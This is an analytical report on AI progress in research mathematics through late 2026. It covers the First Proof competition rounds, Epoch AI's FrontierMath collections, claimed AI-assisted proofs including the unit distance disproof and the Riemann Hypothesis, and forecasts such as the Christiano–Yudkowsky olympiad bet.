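In the second round, which ran from March to June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems built on models that the public could use, and ran every system themselves. They asked mathematicians from many fields for problems with proofs of up to eight pages, compared with five in the first round. Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

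In the organisers' blind refereeing, seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution. By the count the organisers later used, ProofCouncil, a scaffold built by academics mainly in Zurich and Aarhus, got seven right, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own got five. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system's total at "six or seven" because some of the solutions were borderline. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200 and ChatGPT's $117.

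In April the contributors screened each candidate problem by giving it to several leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to 30 minutes. The organisers discarded one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems. Plotting their zero scores beside a later model's score would therefore show a sudden rise, partly because of how the organisers selected the problems. The screening did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because its developer did not offer it on the privacy terms the organisers required.

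A system can pass by adapting a published proof, as happened with Richard Schwartz's problem. In 2025 he published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, which settled a conjecture almost 50 years old. For First Proof he set a version with flat triangles that could stretch and shrink, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve it fairly quickly, that someone who didn't might need years, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. Two of the three kept his labels for points and lines but did not cite the paper.

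The systems had done what he described as the graduate student's task. They had to recognise that the paper was relevant, understand the proof and translate it to a different kind of map. But the problem did not test whether they could have found the original idea. By contrast, on a problem about randomly evolving curves that had taken three mathematicians four or five weeks to solve, one system found an approach that differed from theirs and impressed the referees.

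The failures were just as varied. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, although one proved something beyond the existing literature and reported that its solution was incomplete. On a problem about weighted coin tosses, two systems' proofs relied on lemmas that did not appear in the papers they cited. One of those lemmas would have nearly settled an open conjecture. Other failures were technical. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because of a fault, and time-outs damaged several runs of Princeton's system.

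### The third round

First Proof ran again in October, testing five systems on ten new problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system.

| | First round, February | Second round, June | Third round, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
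| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Referees, four grades | Referees, scores from −1 to 1 |
| OpenAI's model | About 5, with some human help | 5 | 7 |
| Best single system | About 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | 6 to 8 | 7 | 10 |

The totals rise, but ten problems are too few to measure the rate of improvement. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem in both rounds would score at least two points higher in the later round about a quarter of the time. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model both gained two points, but ProofCouncil uses OpenAI's models, so the gains are not independent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against pooling the two refereed rounds, because the problems and the scoring both changed. If the problems with longer proofs were harder, the scores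 understate the improvement.

The cost per solution fell more clearly than the scores rose. It dropped from about $23 in June to about $5 in October for OpenAI's model, and from roughly $450 to $210 for ProofCouncil. The last two solutions were still expensive. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36, a difference of more than $900 per extra solution. The organisers worry that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

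Other results from October show that the software around a model, called a scaffold, can greatly affect how many problems it solves. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the academic scaffold MerLean, which also used Astra along with a smaller OpenAI model, solved only four problems. Astra had solved seven without MerLean. A scaffold that is bad, or suited to other problems, can apparently prevent a model from using much of its ability.

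The organisers also began to penalise wrong answers. Referees could give negative marks for correctness, a blank scored zero, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Siege, a set of instructions that Anthropic wrote for Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems and got three of the other five right. Astra got seven right, but a mathematician reading every submission would have read two bad proofs from Siege and three from Astra, so the systems differ less in trustworthiness than their totals suggest.

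The fifth system, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It solved nothing and cost about $2,000. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it at least ten months behind the leading models, whereas Epoch AI had measured a gap of about four months for open-weight models on general benchmarks. Humanize and Siege ran without web search, which the other three systems had, so part of the difference may come from access to the literature. Even so, a model can be close to the leading models on general benchmarks and far behind them at research mathematics.

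The solutions improved less in writing than in correctness. Referees found the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative marks for exposition, although nine out of ten were correct.

### Problems that nobody has solved

When a system solves nine out of ten problems, the next version can gain only one more. Burnham wrote in May 2026 that designers of new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one of four things: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, and reliance on human experts being better than AI. First Proof gave up easy grading. Epoch AI kept automatic grading for its two newest collections but used problems that no human had solved.

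FrontierMath: Open Problems began in January 2026 with a pilot set of 14 problems. The contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it, with answers ranging from about a week to ten years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says that these guesses may be no better than noise.

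Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the pilot. They could generally solve easier versions with known answers but showed little promise on the real problems. They sometimes persisted with numerical optimization where a conceptual approach was probably necessary, or identified a problem as open and stopped trying. Epoch AI made simple attempts in the companies' web apps, so the results are weak evidence about what the models could have done with a good scaffold.

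By the full launch in July, Epoch AI had a standard procedure. Each model gets four attempts per problem, with a million tokens of output for each attempt and tools for writing code and searching the web. Epoch AI's editors sort the problems into four grades of importance. The lowest grade, "moderately interesting", is for problems that are at least ten years old and that at least two teams have worked on. The highest grade, breakthrough, is for problems whose solutions would be candidates for the best result of the year in all of mathematics. The polynomial that Litt wants for the group M23 would count as a major advance, one grade below a breakthrough.

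Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the collection can provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's achievements. A famous result such as the unit distance disproof shows that AI can solve an important problem, but not what share of important problems it can solve. The collection will give only a rough answer, because some of its problems probably have no solution that the checking programs could accept. The required object may not exist or may be too large. Epoch AI estimates that the share of such problems is very likely more than 10% and probably less than 40%. If it were 25%, even a perfect system could solve only three quarters of the collection.

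The collection is also unsuitable for measuring a jump. Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch AI removes it, because later models could find the answer online. A model that would have solved the same problem a month later gets no credit, and the remaining problems tend to be harder for AI. Epoch AI therefore publishes no percentage score for individual models, but it can report which grades of problem AI has solved so far.

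In January, Epoch AI wrote down the reasons it might later discount a solution: a human had supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, a company had used a month of supercomputer time on a search, or the checking program had accepted something weaker than the contributor intended. Epoch AI made these criteria and its grades of importance public before anyone had a result to defend.

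On 1 September Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them, and each has a formal statement in Lean that a system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. This removes two weaknesses of the other collection. Lean can check a general proof as well as a counterexample, so the answer need not be a concrete object. The fixed budget keeps a company from raising its score by spending more. But the set covers only the subjects that interested Erdős, and each solved problem is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between systems will mean little.

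### Mathematics compared with other work

If only mathematics were in a Fast world, its scores should have risen faster than AI's scores on other tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, allows a rough comparison. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. General ability therefore rose at about its usual rate while the best Tier 4 score went from 5% to 97.6%.

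Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for mathematics and software benchmarks. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a general score of 164 and led in software with 167. Astra's mathematics score was four points above its general score, equal to three or four months of progress at the usual rate. If its mathematics had jumped nine months ahead of the general trend, the gap should have been about 11 points.

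Four points is much closer to the four-month jump in the adjusted Tier 4 figures, though the agreement could be partly luck. A lead in one month does not show when it arose, and OpenAI's models may already have been strong in mathematics a year earlier. The mathematics index could also understate Astra's ability, because once a model has solved nearly all the problems in a benchmark, the benchmark cannot measure how much harder a problem the model could solve.

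Anthropic's Claude provides some further evidence. Its mathematics has usually lagged behind its general ability, but the gap shrank to within a point with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so its mathematics must have improved faster. Taking all the results together, AI probably improved somewhat faster at mathematics than at other work in 2026, by months of progress rather than years.

METR's time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, also show the general trend. A model's horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three and a half hours and reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months. By either estimate,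 progress in software had sped up well before the summer of 2026, so a recent acceleration in mathematics would not by itself make mathematics unusual.

We can't tell from METR's time horizons whether AI progress in mathematics outpaced progress in software that summer. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 in the spring, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks were becoming too short for the best models just before Tier 4 became too easy. Comparing the two fields over the following months would require longer software tasks from METR and harder mathematics problems from Epoch AI, tested on the same models.

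## Open problems solved with AI

Fixed problem sets measure how often AI succeeds, but judging the importance of its best results requires looking at open problems that mathematicians already cared about. In January 2026, AI was solving minor Erdős problems, and by November it had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The record consists almost entirely of successes, and outsiders have checked only some of them.

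| 2026 | Problem | Subfield | Kind of result | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance problem | Discrete geometry | Counterexample | Confirmed by nine mathematicians |
| July | Cycle double cover conjecture | Graph theory | Proof | Reported |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | Algebraic geometry | Counterexample | Reported, and analysed by Tao |
| August | OpenAI's ten results | Several | Mixed | Announced by OpenAI |
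| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Analysis | Example of breakdown | Lean proof, which experts believe |
| October | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Most subfields | Mixed | About 42% of main results in Lean, three papers withdrawn |
| November | Riemann Hypothesis | Number theory | Proof | Confirmed by independent checks of the Lean proof |
| November | Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Analysis | Example of breakdown | Claimed |

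### Before May 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early success at finding new constructions. A language model writes a program that builds an object, a second program scores the object, and the model tries to improve the best programs. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. DeepMind tried it on about 50 open problems and reported improvements on roughly a fifth. The method needs a score that rises as the object gets better, so it is good at breaking records but can't prove a general theorem.

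The first big claim about Erdős problems was a mistake. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom corrected him. Bloom's website lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Three months later, Harmonic's Aristotle produced an original solution to a minor problem on the list.

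### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n. A finer grid can give more. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are a unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far from the edge then has 12 neighbours at unit distance, so a large grid has almost 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√1105, each such point has 32 of these neighbours, because 1,105 is a sum of two squares in several ways.

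In 1946 Erdős used this idea to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, because log log n keeps growing. He conjectured that this happens for every arrangement, so no fixed exponent above 1 is possible. In 1984 three mathematicians proved an upper limit of about n^(4/3), which nobody has improved. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

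OpenAI's model showed that some fixed exponent above 1 is possible for arrangements of arbitrarily many points. Alon and colleagues simplified the proof and calculated an exponent from it that exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an excess that small, the number of points, n, would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. But the conjecture concerned what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed exponent above 1 refutes it.

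### How the disproof works

A grid point that is a steps across and b steps up can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. After rescaling, two points are one unit apart if their difference is a number of size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. The more numbers of size 1 there are, the more neighbours each point has at that distance. Some of them come from primes that factorize in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. Each further prime that factorizes this way roughly doubles the number of ways to combine factors into a number of size 1. But it also requires a finer grid with more points, which is why Erdős's exponent falls back to 1.

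The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In a suitable system of degree 2f, an ordinary prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f. Each number in this system has f complex coordinates. The construction takes all the numbers that fit in a certain f-dimensional box and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. The model used number systems in which a number with size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so adding such a number moves a point only slightly within the box and usually leads to another point of the set.

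If the box contains n = Aᶠ points, and each has about Bᶠ neighbours at unit distance, there are about n^(1 + log B ÷ log A) unit-distance pairs. With the invented values A = 1,000 and B = 2, the exponent is about 1.1 however large f becomes. Keeping B above 1 is difficult because the numbers in the system can become more thinly spread as the degree rises, which could cancel the gain from the extra combinations. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of number systems in which this thinning stays limited, and the model used one of them.

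Nearly all the parts of the model's argument already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce numbers with the right properties, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built a tower stronger than the one required. Other mathematicians had used such towers to construct codes and pack spheres. High-dimensional sets of numbers are a natural choice for those problems, which are themselves high-dimensional, but a much less natural one for points in a plane. Alon and colleagues identify the unlimited increase in degree as a new ingredient. The model made an unexpected connection and worked out the details, but it didn't need to invent a theory.

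The model's argument was also harder than necessary. It used many primes once each, which required controlling how all of them split. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that using one prime many times was enough.

### The companion remarks

According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. By that account, the model solved the problem autonomously. Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the solution came from OpenAI's usual evaluation of a model. OpenAI has not said how many other problems the model failed to solve.

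OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought that checking went smoothly because the argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

The nine mathematicians agreed that the result was important. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, without hesitation, and he thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of what might follow. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

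They were more reserved about what they had learned from it. Bloom answered "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better. They had learned that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but the proof contained no powerful new geometric tools. Sawin tried to extend the method to two related problems and met serious obstacles in both. Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. Readers would assume that a human author who left out those citations had not known the work, but this is harder to assume of a model, which has in some sense read nearly everything.

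OpenAI had contacted at least some of these experts, so it had a say in who commented first. But they publicly endorsed a proof that anyone in the field could check, and their criticisms make their praise more believable. Gowers also predicted that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss afterwards as easier than expected.

### July and August

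The cycle double cover conjecture is about 50 years old. It states that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. Alberto reports that on 10 July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, returned a proof after an hour. The user had told it to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

Ten days later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on X that Claude Fable, working alone, had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes this map. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial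 formula undoes the map.

A counterexample to this is easy to check, even though it took decades to find. A computer algebra program can compute the determinant and confirm that two different points map to the same point. Terence Tao tried to understand where Fable's example came from in a long exchange with GPT-5.6, and thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found it. The problem belongs to algebraic geometry, which AI had barely affected by May. But the counterexample is a single explicit formula, and Litt thinks the subject usually needs new theory.

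Before the end of July, two more people had announced counterexamples, one to a 30-year-old conjecture about routing flows through networks and the other to a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell's about electric charges. On 1 August OpenAI published its ten results, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist. Sofic groups are those that finite permutations can approximate, and nobody had known whether every group is sofic. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. OpenAI's Noam Brown added that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including Millennium Prize Problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Apart from the Jacobian example, the results of these weeks are safer to treat as claims, because most first appeared in posts by the people or companies that had obtained them.

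### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down.

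The effort was far larger than any OpenAI had described before. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. They took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, and another model spent 17 hours on the Lean proof. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, their combined running time was about a century.

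OpenAI says it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two had in fact been working on the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this. Even if OpenAI's account is true, the rumour was useful, because knowing that someone has solved a related problem tells a team where to look. The solution therefore doesn't clearly show what AI can do unaided.

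Human mathematicians were also close to an answer. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The mathematicians NPR interviewed believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans". The paper also does not match the Lean proof, but Anders Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem.

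On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. Alpöge released a much more famous result on the same day, and the Navier–Stokes claim has had little attention.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are too hard for computers to solve even approximately. Another is a solution to the free group factor problem, which specialists in operator algebras had worked on since the 1940s. A third is a weakened form of the Riemann Hypothesis.

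The model needed very little human help. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says nearly all the results came from a simple prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that some mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. If so, that would be evidence of an ability that Brown said Astra lacked in August, but OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about it.

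Outsiders have checked only part of this work. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether the company or outside experts found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but he expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

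The quality of the writing was as uneven as the checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that citations of other people's work had improved in the papers he looked at. One proof affected the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, quotes him as saying that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof even then. He was glad the problem was solved but had no explanation of why the answer was right.

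### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis implies a limit on how irregular the primes can be. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that there are 78,498 primes below a million and that Gauss's formula predicts about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting the primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Riemann proposed that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, have real part exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones.

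Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's result that month ruled out real parts above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, that is about 10⁷⁰, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis gives about 10⁴⁰. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

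In August, Anthropic had published an attempt on the hypothesis that fell short of a proof. Alpöge says he began serious work on 6 October, the day OpenAI published its manuscripts. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises his account, in which he tried several approaches with Claude before a combination of methods produced the breakthrough on 15 November. A day later they had a proof of a more general statement covering a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He set the direction, but Claude suggested the key ideas for combining existing methods, some of which he says he doesn't fully understand.

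By Alpöge's account, the proof was not autonomous. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes. Only Alpöge can say how many approaches failed. He works for the company that sells Claude and released the proof the day after the company went public, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about how he divides the credit.

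Several independent checkers accepted the proof, so readers don't have to take one person's word that it is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that dozens of people also compiled the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume its own conclusion. Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, but Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them independently and found no errors.

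Formal acceptance will take longer. Before it considers a prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

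Mathematicians don't yet know how much new mathematics the proof contains. In March, Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In November, he said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof and compared the method to strip mining, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof basically contained all the number theory of the last 50 years. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London considers the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

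These comments suggest that known theory, combined on an enormous scale, was enough, which would fit Tao's second possibility better than his first. But they are early impressions of a proof that nobody has fully understood. A shorter version would be easier to judge, and Datta reports that one team has already compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000. If that version is correct, most of the original's length was not needed to express its ideas.

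### Sweeping a list and pursuing one problem

In the remarks on the unit distance problem, Litt wrote that a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from "trawling through entire problem lists and solving some portion of the listed problems".

OpenAI's October release is the largest example of a sweep. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, which suggests that it solved about 9%. This estimate is rough because some of the results may be wrong, a group may not correspond to one problem, and OpenAI left out results it did not consider significant. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, but Sutherland wants it to because they would show what kinds of problem are still too hard.

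The Navier–Stokes and Riemann efforts each pursued a single famous problem, which is in one way a better test of AI's ability than a sweep through a list of problems. The problems solved in a sweep may just be the ones that suit AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this explanation was reasonable for the earlier results but fails for the Riemann Hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

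That is a good answer to the charge that AI's defenders picked the problem afterwards, but some selection remains because companies pursue several famous problems and announce the ones they solve. OpenAI's October release contained no solutions to the five Millennium problems then outstanding, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also seems to have used easier problems to decide where to direct its computing power, since it tried smaller teams on the Euler equations before committing 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes.

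Alpöge's project was closer to Litt's picture of human work in its persistence. The Riemann Hypothesis had fascinated him all his life, and he concentrated on it for six weeks. But Litt had described persistence together with understanding, as they usually occur in human mathematics, and Alpöge finished with a proof he did not understand. Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

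### Whether the results amount to a jump

The problems became more significant in roughly the order a gradualist would expect. Minor Erdős problems came first, then one of Erdős's most famous problems, then an 87-year-old conjecture in algebraic geometry, then a Millennium problem that people were close to solving, and finally the best-known open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI notes that the Riemann announcement came exactly six months after the unit distance one. AI Impacts' measure of a jump can't be applied because there is no numerical scale of significance with an earlier trend to extend. On any reasonable scale, though, the steps were very large for such short intervals.

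These results are also hard to compare because the amount of human help and computing varied. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem without mathematical help, the Navier–Stokes proof used 10,000 agents, and an expert guided the Riemann proof for six weeks. The step from the weakened Riemann Hypothesis in October to the full one in November therefore does not measure six weeks of improvement in AI, since the two results came from different companies and only the second had a number theorist guiding the work. Claude might have been able to prove the full hypothesis a few months earlier if Alpöge had tried this combination of methods then.

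The October manuscripts may be better evidence of AI's ability, because one model produced them with simple prompts and modest computing. If the Unique Games proof and the weakened Riemann Hypothesis hold up, then by October AI was able to solve very hard problems in different subfields without an expert's guidance. Five months earlier, the best known autonomous result was a counterexample to one conjecture in discrete geometry. This difference is the most convincing sign of rapid improvement in the sequence, but outsiders are still checking the October results, and nobody tested the May model on the same 4,000 problems.

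People might soon have settled the two most famous problems anyway. Buckmaster and others were closing in on Navier–Stokes. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and it takes a completely different approach. Conrad, who was his doctoral adviser, found it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it was not fit to submit. If his proof succeeds, one very determined person could prove the Riemann Hypothesis without AI, so it is less certain that proving it required ability far beyond a human's.

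The successes also spread from discrete geometry in May to graph theory and algebraic geometry in July, analysis in September and number theory in November, and the October release covered most of mathematics. The order partly reflects which problems people chose to try. AI's ability is still uneven within number theory. The day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that a race to find elliptic curves of high rank had shown AI's current limits. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its points with fractional coordinates are. The race is a search for explicit examples, which many mathematicians had thought AI was best at.

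According to reports listed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, Anthropic said in early December that its unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The findings should be treated as a claim until other researchers have checked them.

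## Bets, forecasts and the observations that would decide

People often decide how much an AI result matters only after they have seen it. Someone who expected fast progress can treat the November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as confirmation, while someone who expected slow progress can point to the number theorist who guided it. A forecast that somebody wrote down beforehand is harder to reinterpret. These are the main ones about mathematics:

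| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters | 2021 | Best score on the MATH benchmark about 13% in mid-2022 and 50% in mid-2025 | About 50% in mid-2022 |
| Christiano | 2021 | Under 8% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025, under 4% for the hardest problem | Gold in 2025, hardest problem unsolved |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | Over 16% chance of gold | Gold in 2025 |
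| Burnham | 2025 | 5% chance that a language model solves problem 3 or 6 at that year's Olympiad, or shows creativity | Models solved problem 3, which was unusually easy |
| Sevilla and Edelman | 2025 | Most likely, AI does the bulk of the work on a famous problem by 2030 | Happened in 2026 |
| Litt | 2025 | 25% chance that AI writes top-journal papers by early 2030 | Open, but Litt expects to lose |
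| Litt | January 2026 | AI alone solves no Millennium problem within ten years | Probably wrong by September 2026 |
| Litt | February 2026 | AI solves two or three First Proof problems | Six to eight |

### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI's takeoff will be gradual. In November 2021 they looked for a question to test their views, and chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Christiano gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests.

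Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits, instead of money. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit, and anyone who had trusted the two men equally would then give him twice Christiano's weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit, and his relative weight would rise by a factor of only 1.1. A reader objected that doubling was far too large a change for one question, and Christiano largely agreed, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

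Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would settle the bet, in a comment on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI system had to exist before the contest, finish each day's three problems in 4.5 hours and submit a single proof per problem, with no credit for partial solutions. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but if a hundred companies made one attempt each, a single success would be enough.

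OpenAI's and Google's language models then solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so on these terms Yudkowsky won. (OpenAI had recruited its own markers, which Christiano had said he would accept if their conclusions looked defensible.)

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up, partly because of how he defined "hardest". In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, an algebra problem that very few contestants solved. But under his rule, problem 3 counts as the hardest when it is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows. In 2025 the hardest problem was number 6, and neither company's model solved it.

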